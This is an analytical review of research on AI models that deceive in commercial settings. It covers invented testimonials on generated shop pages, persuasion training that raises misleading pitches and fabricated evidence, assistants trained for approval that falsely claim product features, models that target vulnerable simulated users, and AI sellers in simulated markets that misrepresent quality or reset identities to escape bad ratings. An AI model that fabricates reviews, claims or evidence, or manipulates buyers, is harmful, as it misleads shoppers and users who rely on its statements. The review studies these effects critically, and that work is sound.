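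Imitation explains the first round of that experiment less well. A model that was continuing a typical shop page ought to have put testimonials in some of the first catalogues, but none had any. A likely reason is that models have learned from marketing advice as well as from shop pages. Marketing guides routinely tell shops to display customer reviews, which is sound advice for a shop that has some. When a user asks for more sales, the model follows that advice even if the shop has no reviews to display. This account fits both the timing and ChatGPT's talk of buyer hesitancy, but no experiment has tested it directly.

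### Could training for approval be responsible?

Invented reviews could also come from a later stage of training. After a model has learned from text, developers commonly adjust it with human feedback so that it gives more of the answers people prefer. People may well prefer a page that looks finished and persuasive to one with an empty review section. If so, this adjustment would unintentionally reward invented testimonials. The reward would come from the approval of the person using the model, whereas El and Zou simulated sales to shoppers.

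As this account would predict, 17 of the 20 participants were satisfied. But each participant saw only one finished page, at the end, and never chose between versions with and without testimonials. Their satisfaction could have come from the layout, or from surprise that the page worked at all.

Telling the two accounts apart would require comparing a model before and after feedback training, much like the comparison needed for learned deception. If approval mattered, the model would invent testimonials more often after the training. Neither experiment made this comparison, because both used finished commercial models. Imitation is the better-supported account for now, mainly because a model must already produce some invented testimonials before feedback can favour them. It is not known how much feedback adds to the effect of imitation.

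### Are invented testimonials only placeholders?

A more forgiving reading is that the invented reviews are placeholders, like the dummy text designers put on unfinished pages for somebody to replace. The sneaker shop had no customers, so any review on its page could only be a sample, and ChatGPT's output for one participant included an instruction to swap in real feedback. On this reading, the model supplied a template that misleads nobody unless it is published, and the seller would be responsible for any later fake review.

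An invented testimonial on an unpublished page is a draft of a fake review, and it doesn't deceive shoppers until it goes live. But good placeholders are easy to recognise because they use labels like "Customer name" or scrambled Latin. ChatGPT wrote testimonials that could pass for real ones and in some cases explained how they would win over buyers, which placeholders can't do. Its one instruction to replace them ended with "if available", with no guidance for users who had no real feedback.

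The common concern that users will publish these pages unchanged is reasonable, since few participants mentioned the reviews, but neither experiment measured whether they would. Nobody in the sneaker study put a page online, and Chen and colleagues worked without users. The share of invented testimonials that reach a live shop could be large or tiny.

In one anecdote from a real project, AI agents invented customer testimonials for a product that had no users yet. In *The Illusion of the One-Day Build*, the pseudonymous developer 0x41414141 describes using the agents to build a free brand-design tool in a day. By this account, the developer asked only for a professional app, but the agents also produced a landing page with six testimonials, complete with names and job titles, and a claim that more than 10,000 brands used the product. The developer deleted the testimonials before launch, along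 with much else, in a clean-up that took over two hours.

If the account is accurate, this is a purer case of unrequested fabrication than anything in the sneaker experiment, because the developer doesn't report asking for sales. But the post includes neither the prompts nor the model's name, and it advertises the services of a developer who values "honest design", so its writer had something to gain from the story. It also isn't evidence that people publish such testimonials, since this developer didn't.

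The developer's proposed fix is one sentence at the start telling the model that the product has no users and that it must not generate testimonials. This may not work reliably. Telling models to "avoid any deceptive or manipulative design patterns" had only modest results in the component study, so it is still worth checking the page. But a ban on testimonials is more specific than a ban on deception, which makes it easier to follow and to verify.

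### No published test on 2026 models

All the models in the two experiments date from 2024 or 2025. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a 2026 model adds customer reviews that its user didn't request. Newer models could do this less often, because developers have had time to respond, or more often, because they can build a whole shop with less supervision, and the older rates don't show which.

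Recent work addresses related questions but not this one. *SusBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents fall for dark patterns on websites, not whether they create them. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) includes cases in which users give a model impossible or conflicting engineering goals without asking it to deceive. The pressure is similar, but the falsehoods concern software development matters such as test results and security flaws. In *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* (2026), Lin proposes an audit of 600 designs from current page-building tools such as Cursor, v0 and Framer AI, using both neutral requests and ones that ask for conversion. The proposal appeared in June, before she had any results to report.

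An audit like Lin's could fill the gap by prompting models for complete shop pages and counting invented reviews separately from attention-grabbing buttons. It would need one set of requests with no sales goal, one with a sales goal, and one that asked for the same number of revisions without mentioning sales. The sneaker experiment lacked the third set, so it is impossible to tell how many of those 11 testimonials came from the goal of selling more shoes and how many from asking ChatGPT to try again.

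## Does training a model to sell make it deceive?

Training a model to sell can make it deceive. In several experiments, models made more false claims after training that rewarded them for winning people over, and in some the increase was very large. The evidence is much weaker in the experiment behind most headlines about AI "learning" to deceive shoppers, in which El and Zou trained a model on the choices of simulated buyers. After training, it made about three more misleading pitches per thousand, a difference that could be due to chance. Unlike the sneaker experiment, these experiments compared models before and after training, but none tested whether training makes a model invent customer reviews.

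### How the sales experiment worked

El and Zou used 1,024 Amazon descriptions of electronic goods for training and a different 1,024 for testing. They prompted two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write one-paragraph pitches that would encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the buyers as 20 characters from a dataset of film roles, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, calls this small artificial audience a significant limitation.

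*Rejection fine-tuning*, the simpler of the two training methods, teaches the model to imitate the winning pitches. In symbols, training tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

L_RFT(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(m_y | a) ]

Here *a* is the product description and *m_y* is the winning pitch plus the reasoning the model wrote before it. π_θ is the probability that the model, with its current internal numbers θ, gives that text, and E is an average over the training products. The loss falls as the winning text becomes more probable, whether or not the pitch is true.

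The second method, *text feedback*, adds a term for predicting the buyers' comments:

L_TFB(θ) = L_RFT(θ) − λ E[ Σ log π_θ(t_i | a, m_1, m_2) ]

The sum runs over the 20 buyers, *t_i* is what buyer *i* thought of the two pitches, and the term's weight, λ, was 1. Unlike a vote, which shows only which pitch won, a comment may show that the buyer liked the choice of colours.

Each training run made one pass through the data and took an hour or two on a single graphics processor, which a small software supplier could afford. The trained and untrained models then wrote pitches for the test products, and GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, judged whether each pitch was misleading.

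### Where the 6.3% and the 14% come from

El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. When the blog Language Log posted the abstract in October 2025, one reader mocked its "spurious precision", but the decimals matter less than what the two figures measure. The paper's ICML 2026 listing still gives the same figures.

The 6.3% is an excess win rate, which is how many percentage points above 50% a trained model scored against its untrained version. Llama won 56.26% of the simulated choices after rejection fine-tuning, an excess of 6.26 points. Nobody bought anything, so the figure does not measure an increase in sales.

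The 14.0% is a relative increase, and it belongs to a different version of Llama. In the paper's current tables, text feedback raised the share of misleading pitches from 2.28% to 2.60%:

(2.60 − 2.28) / 2.28 = 14.0%

Text feedback raised Llama's win rate by 5.93 percentage points and its rate of misleading pitches by 0.32 points, or about three pitches across 1,024 products. The version with the 6.26-point gain showed a smaller rise in misleading pitches, from 2.28% to 2.41%, or 5.7% in relative terms. The abstract thus combines the higher win rate of one method with the higher deception figure of the other.

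The 14% increase is smaller than the judge's own inconsistency. GPT-4o assessed the pitches three times, flagging 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's pitches and 28, 26 and 26 of those from the model trained with text feedback. The two models' counts differed in only one round, which accounts for the whole increase.

GPT-4o seems to have some ability to tell misleading pitches from acceptable ones. When El and Zou checked 20 pitches by hand, GPT-4o had flagged eight of the ten they considered misleading and none of the ten they considered acceptable. But this check is too small to establish that GPT-4o is accurate enough to measure a difference of three pitches in 1,024. El and Zou also worded their question loosely. They asked GPT-4o whether the pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive trade practices, but never directly asked whether it contained a claim missing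 from the product description.

### Eight comparisons instead of one

The paper has better evidence than its headline figure. El and Zou repeated the experiment with buyers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The table below shows the results for both sets of buyers, converted from the published percentages into pitches per 1,024 and averaged over the judge's three rounds.

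| Model and buyers | Training method | Excess win rate, points | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, film characters | Rejection fine-tuning | +0.08 | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, film characters | Text feedback | +0.52 | 9.3 | 13.0 |
| Llama, film characters | Rejection fine-tuning | +6.26 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| Llama, film characters | Text feedback | +5.93 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
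| Qwen, demographic profiles | Rejection fine-tuning | +3.99 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | Text feedback | +7.75 | 12.0 | 12.7 |
| Llama, demographic profiles | Rejection fine-tuning | +8.82 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama, demographic profiles | Text feedback | +7.09 | 25.0 | 36.7 |

Misleading pitches increased in all eight comparisons, which is hard to dismiss as luck, although the comparisons aren't independent because they share untrained models. The largest increase, in the last row, appeared in all three rounds of judging by GPT-4o, which flagged 22, 24 and 29 pitches before training and 33, 36 and 41 after.

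The size of the effect is much less certain. An untrained model has had no exposure to either group of buyers, so its two "before" figures should differ only by chance. For Qwen they differ by 2.7 pitches, almost as much as the rise behind the headline figure of 14%. If misleading pitches occur independently, a count of about 25 will typically vary by roughly five between samples, so even the rise from 25.0 to 36.7 is suggestive at best when taken alone.

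El and Zou describe their results as robust, but the standard deviations they give only measure how much GPT-4o's verdicts varied between rounds, not how much the results would change if someone trained the model again. The paper's main table also understates the average relative rise for the film-character buyers. It gives 19.4% because the average includes the untrained models, whose rise is zero. Without them the average is 29.1%, the figure in the appendix.

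So the experiment gives some evidence that training on buyers' choices makes pitches slightly more misleading. It doesn't support a precise percentage.

### Did the misleading pitches win the sales?

The table gives little support to the usual account of this experiment, that the models learned to lie because lying sold. With the film characters as buyers, rejection fine-tuning increased Qwen's misleading pitches by 57% but barely changed its win rate. With the demographic profiles, text feedback gave Qwen one of the largest gains in win rate in the table, with less than one extra misleading pitch. With both sets of buyers, Llama made more sales after rejection fine-tuning than after text feedback, and misled them less.

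El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between winning and harmful output in eight of ten cases across their sales, election and social-media tasks. Each case compares only three models, an untrained one and two trained versions of it, which is very little data for a correlation. An appendix figure covering both audiences plots only the combinations where winning and harmful output both rose.

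The extra deception that GPT-4o flagged could explain only a small part of Llama's sales gain. Text feedback raised the share of misleading pitches by 0.32 percentage points. Even if every one of those extra pitches won, where an ordinary pitch would have won half the time, they would account for only 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16 points of the 5.93-point rise in win rate. Milder exaggeration that GPT-4o didn't flag could have contributed more.

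Most of the gain presumably came from style. In one published example, for a watch case, the untrained model's pitch begins "Protect your Garmin Fenix 5X" and does not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch begins with "Upgrade" and advertises "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it describes a "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentions silicone. The livelier opening could have won over buyers even without the silicone claim. El and Zou note that a simulated audience may prefer text in its own style.

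People also preferred the trained model's pitches. The researchers showed 49 pairs of pitches to paid participants, 38 of whom passed the attention checks, and asked which pitch in each pair would make them more likely to buy. The trained model's pitch got 520 of 925 votes, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result, which is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini's choices between pitches resemble people's. The result is very unlikely to be chance if every vote is independent, but the votes may not be, because each person voted on many pairs. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the trained model's 49 pitches would have been misleading, so the vote can't show whether false claims persuade people.

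The abstract also stresses that the misleading claims appeared even though the prompt told the models to stay truthful. This shows that such an instruction doesn't guarantee truthfulness. However, the untrained models also produced misleading pitches under the same instruction. Every version of the experiment included the instruction, so there is no way to tell how much deception it prevented.

### What choosing the winners can and can't do

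Some arithmetic shows how training on winners could raise deception without anybody wanting it. The numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a share *p* of a model's pitches is misleading, and a misleading pitch beats an honest one with probability *w*. If the model writes two pitches independently, there are three possibilities:

- Both are misleading, with probability *p*², and the winner is certain to be misleading.
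- One is misleading and the other honest, with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the misleading one wins with probability *w*.
- Both are honest, and so is the winner.

The share of misleading pitches among the winners is therefore

*p′* = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*

With Llama's starting rate of 2.28% and *w* = 0.6, 2.73% of the winning pitches are deceptive. A model trained to imitate the winners therefore learns from a slightly higher share of deceptive pitches than it wrote. If it writes no deceptive pitches (*p* = 0), none of the winners are deceptive (*p′* = 0), whatever the value of *w*, so choosing between pitches can only amplify a tactic that the model already uses.

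The change can also be written as

*p′* − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*w* − 1)

The share of misleading pitches stays the same if they win exactly half their contests and shrinks if they win fewer. Buyers who notice and punish exaggeration would therefore train the model to be more honest. Training did reduce one kind of falsehood in El and Zou's social-media task, where Llama wrote posts to win likes from the film characters. After text feedback, the share of posts containing numbers that weren't in the source article fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

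The formula also shows that deception could have helped Qwen sell even though its overall win rate stayed flat. If 1% of pitches used a misleading tactic, those pitches could win most of their contests and barely change the total. Checking this requires *w*, the win rate of misleading pitches against honest ones, which the published tables don't include.

Rare tactics take a long time to spread. With *w* = 0.6, a rare tactic becomes about a fifth more common in each round of a model writing new pitches and learning from the winners. A tactic that starts in one in a million pitches would need about 50 rounds to reach 1%. El and Zou used one round, with two pitches for each of 1,024 products. A tactic that the model used once in 10,000 pitches would most likely not have appeared in any of them.

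The rule that zero stays at zero strictly applies only to the selected text. A model generalises from its training, so learning from many boastful pitches might make it more likely to invent a fact, even if none of those pitches contained an invented one. Language models also rarely give a fluent sentence a probability of exactly zero. In practice, the starting rate and the number of rounds matter most.

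### Larger effects from longer training

The most extensive recent experiment is reported in Wei, Desai and colleagues' *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), which used criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a larger one played the juror. The prosecutor had three turns to argue for conviction and was supposed to use only the listed evidence, so the researchers could check its claims against a fixed record. At each of 100 training steps, it wrote new arguments and received new scores.

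Training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that score well. The score was the change in the juror's belief in conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised a sceptical juror's belief from 10% to 59% on average before training, and to 96% after it. Over the same training, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

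The researchers then tested the trained models in a house-selling game, where a seller tries to persuade a buyer to attend a viewing and the true features of the house are known. The models had been trained only on court cases, yet both invented substantially more claims about houses than before training, and the number more than doubled for the larger model. A model may therefore become a more dishonest seller without any training on sales.

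Wei and colleagues also provide something like the missing *w*. They examined 8,800 court arguments, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and prompt used. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most strongly associated with a large change of belief. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes, so the models could persuade without deceiving, but the reward did not favour honest methods. These are correlations in simulated exchanges, and the same model played the juror and judged which tactics appeared, so the results need confirmation with other judges and with people.

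A shopping assistant became even less reliable after it was trained to win users' approval. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models that some of the team had earlier fine-tuned to please users choosing between products. The user could see only the prices and asked whether a product had a particular feature. The table shows how often a Llama model said the cheapest product had the feature.

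| What the assistant's information said about the feature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These are increases of 64 and 56 percentage points in false or unsupported claims, compared with 0.32 points behind the 14% headline. The training feedback measured satisfaction rather than sales, but the claims are the kind that sellers make. A separate test of what the model treated as true suggested that it still had the correct information but had become less inclined to report it. Wei and colleagues found that training on their court cases also made models worse at recognising claims they had made up, which is partly the opposite result. Both effects raise the rate of false claims, so both count as learned deception in the sense used for Marta K., which doesn't require the model to know that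 it is lying.

The timing of the feedback helps explain the shopping result. According to *RLHS* (2025), the paper the trained assistants come from, users who rate a conversation right after it ends don't yet know whether the product suits them. A confident false answer pleases them at that moment. El and Zou's simulated buyers were in a similar position, since they chose between pitches and never received the goods.

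A small average effect can also hide serious deception of a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. El and Zou's majority vote would hardly ever reward a trick that worked on only one of 20 buyers, but a shop that trains on individual purchases would reward it each time it produced a sale.

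### The reward can also favour honesty

Training a model to persuade doesn't have to make it more deceptive. The house-selling game comes from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), in which researchers used reinforcement learning to make models deceive less. People decide what the training rewards, even when no one chooses the resulting tactic.

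Wei and colleagues tried several ways to make their prosecutor model more honest. Describing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. In some cases the model's written reasoning acknowledged the prohibition, but its argument still used the forbidden tactics. Teaching the model to recognise fabricated evidence made it almost perfect at that task but hardly changed its behaviour as a prosecutor.

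A direct penalty was more effective. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of forbidden tactic in an argument. With a sceptical juror, the reward for persuasion was at most 0.9, so using three types would cancel it. After 200 steps, the models used about 55% fewer types of forbidden tactics, though the penalty reduced pressure tactics more than false claims. It also made the models less persuasive than those trained only to change the juror's mind, so a firm that cares only about sales would have a reason to leave it out.

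At least one commercial developer has included honesty in the reward. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained a price-negotiation agent for Alibaba's travel platform Fliggy. Its rewards included rule-based checks on whether it followed guardrails against over-promising and inventing facts. In a live test on 9,653 customer conversations, the agent's task success rate was 5.94 points higher than that of an older dialogue system. The test didn't compare the agent with the same model before training, so it can't show whether training made the agent more or less honest. It does suggest that a company can reward persuasion and honesty together and still see a commercial benefit.

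Models are also now being trained on real market results. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to write ads that resemble past successes. Its reward came from a second model that predicted which of two ads had performed better and was right about 57% of the time on new pairs. Such a noisy signal would reward any single tactic only weakly. The researchers guarded against over-optimisation by monitoring the training and asking people which ads they preferred, but those preferences don't show whether an ad's claims are true.

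### Pitches and arguments, but no reviews

In all these experiments, the models wrote sales pitches, courtroom arguments or replies to users. None could post a review or create a customer account. The silicone watch case and a false answer about a product feature are both misrepresentations in the seller's own voice. The question put to GPT-4o about deceptive trade practices could cover an invented testimonial inside a pitch, but El and Zou didn't count testimonials separately.

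The closest parallel to the fake review is in the Old Bailey cases, where the evidence includes witness statements. A prosecutor that invents testimony credits someone with an experience they never reported, much as the review does with Marta K. But Wei and colleagues counted all invented evidence together, so their results don't show how often testimony was invented.

Training on sales would plausibly increase fake reviews if the model already wrote some. ChatGPT wrote them on as many as 11 of the 20 final pages for the sneaker shop, where users had asked for more sales or sign-ups, so the starting rate on whole pages can be well above zero. The Amazon study by He and colleagues suggests that fake reviews help products sell, which would make *w* greater than one half. Together, these findings suggest how a page-writing model could learn to invent more customers, but they come from different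 systems and markets.

Researchers could test this directly by training a page-writing model to sell and comparing how often it invents reviews before and after, using the same prompts. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) addresses a different question, whether agents deceive under competition without such training, and describes it as untested before its own experiments. The training test would need to be large. If a model invented reviews on 10% of pages and those pages won 60% of their contests, one round of selection would raise the share among the winners to only 11.8%. If the trained model matched that share, researchers would need roughly 4,700 pages from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

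## What do AI sellers do in simulated markets with customer ratings?

AI sellers in simulated markets often advertise low-quality goods as high-quality, and some drop their seller identity to escape bad ratings. None has faked a review, but in every simulation whose rules are public, sellers had no way to post, buy or delete ratings, which came from buyers or from a formula.

Unlike the training experiments, these markets have a reputation system, which is a platform's public record of buyers' ratings of a seller. A seller who lies about a product may win a sale today but lose several later, once the ratings fall. This gives the seller a second reason to deceive, which is to undermine the ratings that could expose the lie.

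### A market where lying pays

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds of trading. The researchers ran each version of the market five times. Goods came in two qualities, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying.

| | High quality | Low quality |
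|---|---|---|
| Cost to the seller | $4 | $2 |
| Fixed price when advertised at this quality | $8 | $3 |
| Value to the buyer | $12 | $4 |

A seller's profit on one sale was

profit = *P*(advertised quality) − *C*(true quality) − *δ* · *E*(advertised quality)

*P* is the price and *C* is the cost. The last term is a penalty that applied only in the version with warrants (explained below), so it is zero here. An honest sale of a high-quality product earned $8 − $4 = $4. Selling a low-quality product as high-quality earned $8 − $2 = $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off.

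The prompt gave each seller the "sole objective" of maximising its total profit. It didn't instruct sellers to cheat, but it allowed them to "advertise any quality regardless of your actual product quality", and its worked examples included the profit from doing so. GPT-4o chose whether to misrepresent a product, but it didn't have to come up with the idea itself.

In each round, a seller could either list products or call a function to "refresh your brand reputation" and re-enter the market. Buyers were prompted to rate honestly and gave each purchase a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Sellers couldn't rate anything, and they couldn't message buyers to offer refunds for praise, as the sellers on Amazon had done. The sellers' prompt neither suggested fake ratings nor forbade them.

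### Five questions about intent

Lei and colleagues say that their sellers "autonomously exploit" weaknesses in the reputation system. The percentages behind this claim come from interviews, which took place outside the market and were not stored in the sellers' memory. In every round, the researchers asked each seller five questions, each with one exploitative and one compliant answer. The table shows how many of the 100 answers in each run were exploitative.

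| Vulnerability | What the exploitative answer meant | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exit strategy | Selling low quality if this were the last round | 100.0% |
| Re-entry | Resetting its identity to clear many bad reviews | 63.4% |
| Initial window | Selling low quality while buyers can't see its history | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Cutting prices to gain a high reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Reputation lag | Acting dishonestly while feedback is delayed | 16.2% |

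Lei and colleagues call these figures "manipulation detection rates", which readers could easily mistake for counts of review tampering. None of the questions covered inventing, buying or removing ratings. The value-imbalance question comes closest, but the ratings it describes would come from real buyers who had got a bargain. It also describes something impossible in this market, because the platform fixed the prices.

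The wording of the other questions matters too. The re-entry question described every seller as having accumulated bad reviews through "past fraudulent behavior", whether or not it had. The exit question offered a choice between selling low quality and choosing to "remain Honest", although selling low quality is honest if the seller advertises it as low quality. So the 100% shows that GPT-4o always picked the profitable answer to a leading hypothetical question.

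### What the sellers did

The sellers' actions were milder than their answers. They reset their identities 10.6 times per run of 100 turns. This count isn't directly comparable with the 63.4%, because the question behind that figure assumed a ruined reputation and sellers could reset only after a certain round. But the resets are the study's best evidence of an attack on the reputation system, because the sellers actually carried them out.

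The results show no sign that many sellers switched to low-quality products as the game ended, even though they could see which round they were in. The average number of low-quality products was 48 in the first round and between 10 and 13 in every later round, including the last. Lei and colleagues did find more talk of deception in the sellers' written reasoning in rounds eight to ten, so the approaching end may have affected that reasoning more than product quality.

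It is less clear how often the sellers lied about quality, because the paper gives two different rates and doesn't explain the difference. In the results that accompany the interviews, 131.6 units per run were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality, or 26.2% of listings. In the comparison with warrants, the figure for the same kind of market was 45.8 units out of 357, or about 13%.

Both rates are far below what a seller concerned only with profit would choose. A seller had $18 per round to spend on production. Nine low-quality products sold as high-quality would earn $54, compared with $16 from four high-quality products sold honestly. Lying also carried no commercial risk, because the buyers could afford everything on offer and bought it all. Lei and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that ratings therefore changed "no sale and no price". But the sellers' prompt included the claim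 that a higher rating "may attract more buyers", which may have discouraged them from lying.

### Making sellers put down a deposit

In the second version of the market, a seller could attach a warrant to a listing, staking a deposit on the truth of its claim. The deposit for a high-quality claim was $8, and a buyer who received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. In the formula, *E* is the deposit and *δ* is 1 after a successful challenge, so a low-quality product sold under a high-quality warrant and successfully challenged earned 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2.

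If buyers challenge a false warrant with probability *p*, the seller can expect to earn 6 − 8*p* dollars from it. Honesty earns $4, so it is more profitable when buyers challenge more than a quarter of false warrants.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Low-quality products sold as high-quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
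| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Deception fell by more than two-thirds, and buyers and sellers both did better. But the published totals show no forfeited deposits. The 14 false listings earned sellers $84, or exactly $6 each, which is the profit on an unpunished lie. Sellers may not have warranted those listings, buyers may not have challenged them, or the totals may omit the penalties. If sellers paid no penalties, the improvement came from sellers lying less from the outset, perhaps because their prompt now described what a false claim could cost them.

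Buyers in Lei and colleagues' data bought every product in both versions, so transactions could rise only because sellers listed more. This is a simpler explanation than Lei and colleagues' view that the rise was a sign buyers trusted warranted goods.

The researchers then posted bad news in a channel that the sellers shared. One message announced higher platform fees, another a price war and a third an urgent loan payment. With ratings alone, sellers then passed off between 7 and 10 low-quality products per run as better ones. Warrants reduced this number to zero after the fee message and to one after the loan message, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 in the price war.

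All the figures under pressure are much lower than the 45.8 in the calmer market, so they give little support to the idea that financial pressure pushes these sellers into fraud. They also don't show that debt makes AI sellers honest, because the runs with bad news also let sellers talk to each other, and either change could explain the lower figures.

### AI sellers and human buyers

In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) had already tested warrants (staked claims) in a market with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. They report "agentic deception" by sellers and find that warrants limited it. According to Lei and colleagues, language models ran the sellers, the buyers were people, and the sellers began advertising deceptively when only ratings restrained them.

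*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper from the same team, reports that warrants had nearly twice the effect of reputation on sales. This is useful evidence about how real buyers behave, which is where most simulations are weakest. It doesn't show where the sellers' deception came from, because that depends on what the researchers told the sellers to do.

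In an earlier trial with 50 participants, the researchers wrote the sellers' deceptive strategies themselves. Mehta's slides, *Improving the Governance of Digital Platforms with Interactive Marketplace Experiments*, describe seven "bot" sellers with fixed strategies. "Always Cheat" made low-quality goods every time. "Bait-and-switch" started out honest and switched between honesty and cheating after each purchase. The bots responded to buyers, but only by rules that a person had chosen, and one slide includes the remark that the cheating "is set up by our choices of producers".

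The bots in that trial could also rebrand for free when their reputation was low, and the habitual cheats did this most often. Buyers supplied the ratings, and none of the seven strategies involved faking them.

The larger study's abstract doesn't specify how much freedom its sellers had. If the sellers followed scripts like these, the researchers chose the tactic and the experiment tests the remedy. If the models could choose between honest and false advertising, the experiment shows goal-driven deception, though the deception is still about the quality of goods.

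### Merchants who invent product features

Sellers in TruthMarketTwin could lie only through their choice between two labels. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied merchants with more freedom to invent claims. Each merchant revised a product listing over several rounds and could add, keep or remove claims such as "organic" or "fully waterproof". The products came from real brand catalogues, so the researchers could check every claim against a record of the item's true features. Four models took the merchant's role: Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

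In the experiments with a reputation system, the prompt set the goal of maximising "LONG-RUN sales". It didn't mention lying, but it included a warning that omitting any attractive feature a rival listed "loses you buyers". A merchant whose product lacked that feature could act on this advice only by making a false claim.

In a separate test with stronger wording, Yang and colleagues examined whether asking for honesty helps. They combined six versions of an honesty instruction with two kinds of pressure. The "win" prompt made beating competitors on attractiveness the merchant's only objective. In the "rival" prompt, they told the merchant that buyers filter by feature, and ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers". The table shows the range across the four models.

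| Pressure | False share of added claims, no honesty instruction | With an honesty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 82–99% | 43–93% |
| Rival | 65–88% | 52–83% |

The models could easily have read "Ignore generic disclaimers" as permission to ignore the honesty instruction in the same prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, since the rates were also high under the "win" prompt, which didn't contain the phrase. But both prompts told the models to match every rival and also to tell the truth, and the models had to break one of those instructions. The rates therefore show what models do under contradictory orders, and are a poor guide to what they would do for a shop that simply asks for more sales.

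The setting was also the most likely to produce lies. Yang and colleagues found that fabrication was negligible when a merchant had a distinctive product but rose sharply when many merchants sold nearly the same thing. The abstract's statement that models fabricate "in a majority of listings" is also imprecise, because the researchers measured the share of added claims that were false, not the share of listings containing a false claim.

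AI buyers preferred listings with false features. Given an honest listing and one that added a single invented feature to the same product, Gemma chose the false listing 80% of the time, and the other three models chose it more often. The buyers had no way to check whether the feature was real. In the arithmetic of training on winners, this corresponds to a *w* of at least 0.8, well above the 0.6 used in the illustration based on El and Zou's experiment.

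### A penalty that needed a reminder

Real platforms seldom know whether a product is waterproof, so Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that relies on complaints alone. After each round, the platform reduces a merchant's reputation by

penalty = *c*(1 + *λr*) · max(0, *D* − *τ*)

*D* is the share of buyers who complain, *r* is the merchant's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. The tolerance *τ* was about 0.075, so an honest merchant that gets mistaken complaints from 5% of its buyers loses nothing.

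If 17.5% complain, the excess is 0.10. With *λ* at about 3.6, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 0.46*c* and one with no reputation left loses 0.10*c*. Trusted merchants lose more because the researchers assume that buyers check these merchants' claims less and so complain less often when misled. A merchant whose reputation falls then sells less.

The tolerance did protect honest merchants, who kept all their sales. Under a strong flat penalty without it, they kept only 91%.

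The penalty alone hardly changed how much the dishonest merchants fabricated. Their claims became more truthful only when the researchers also sent a short note after a merchant's reputation had fallen. The note said that the merchant's last change was hurting it and continued: "Reverse that specific change this round." A version with memory also reminded the merchant in later rounds not to bring the change back.

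With the penalty and the remembered note, the share of added claims that were false settled at 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma. These shares were 57 and 62 percentage points lower than for merchants who faced no penalty and got a neutral note, which implies unpenalised rates somewhere between 73% and 82%. The reductions for the other two models were 17 and 34 points.

Yang and colleagues attribute this honesty to self-interest rather than compliance with an instruction. Their strongest evidence is that the note never mentions truth, and that a neutral note sent at the same moments had no effect. But the effective note contains an instruction to undo the last change, and a merchant that had just added a false claim would become more honest simply by obeying. The researchers also report that a version sent every round, not only after a fall in reputation, made merchants honest even when their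 reputation was safe. They count that result as compliance, and it suggests that a note can change behaviour without any lost sales. The failure of the penalty alone also suggests that lost sales had little effect on these models' behaviour without an instruction on how to respond.

Merchants in this market couldn't tamper with their ratings, because a formula set them and buyers wrote no reviews. The formula turned a merchant's level of fabrication into a complaint rate, and the complaint rate into stars. The closest thing to an attack came when the researchers told merchants how much fabrication would go unpenalised and advised them to stay just under that limit. The models were bad at this, and between 47% and 77% of the claims they added were false, far too many to escape the penalty.

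### One fraudster with many names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) is the simulation whose description sounds most like review fraud. It models a "Sybil attack", in which one actor can pose as many separate sellers or customers, but the fraudster in this simulation poses only as sellers.

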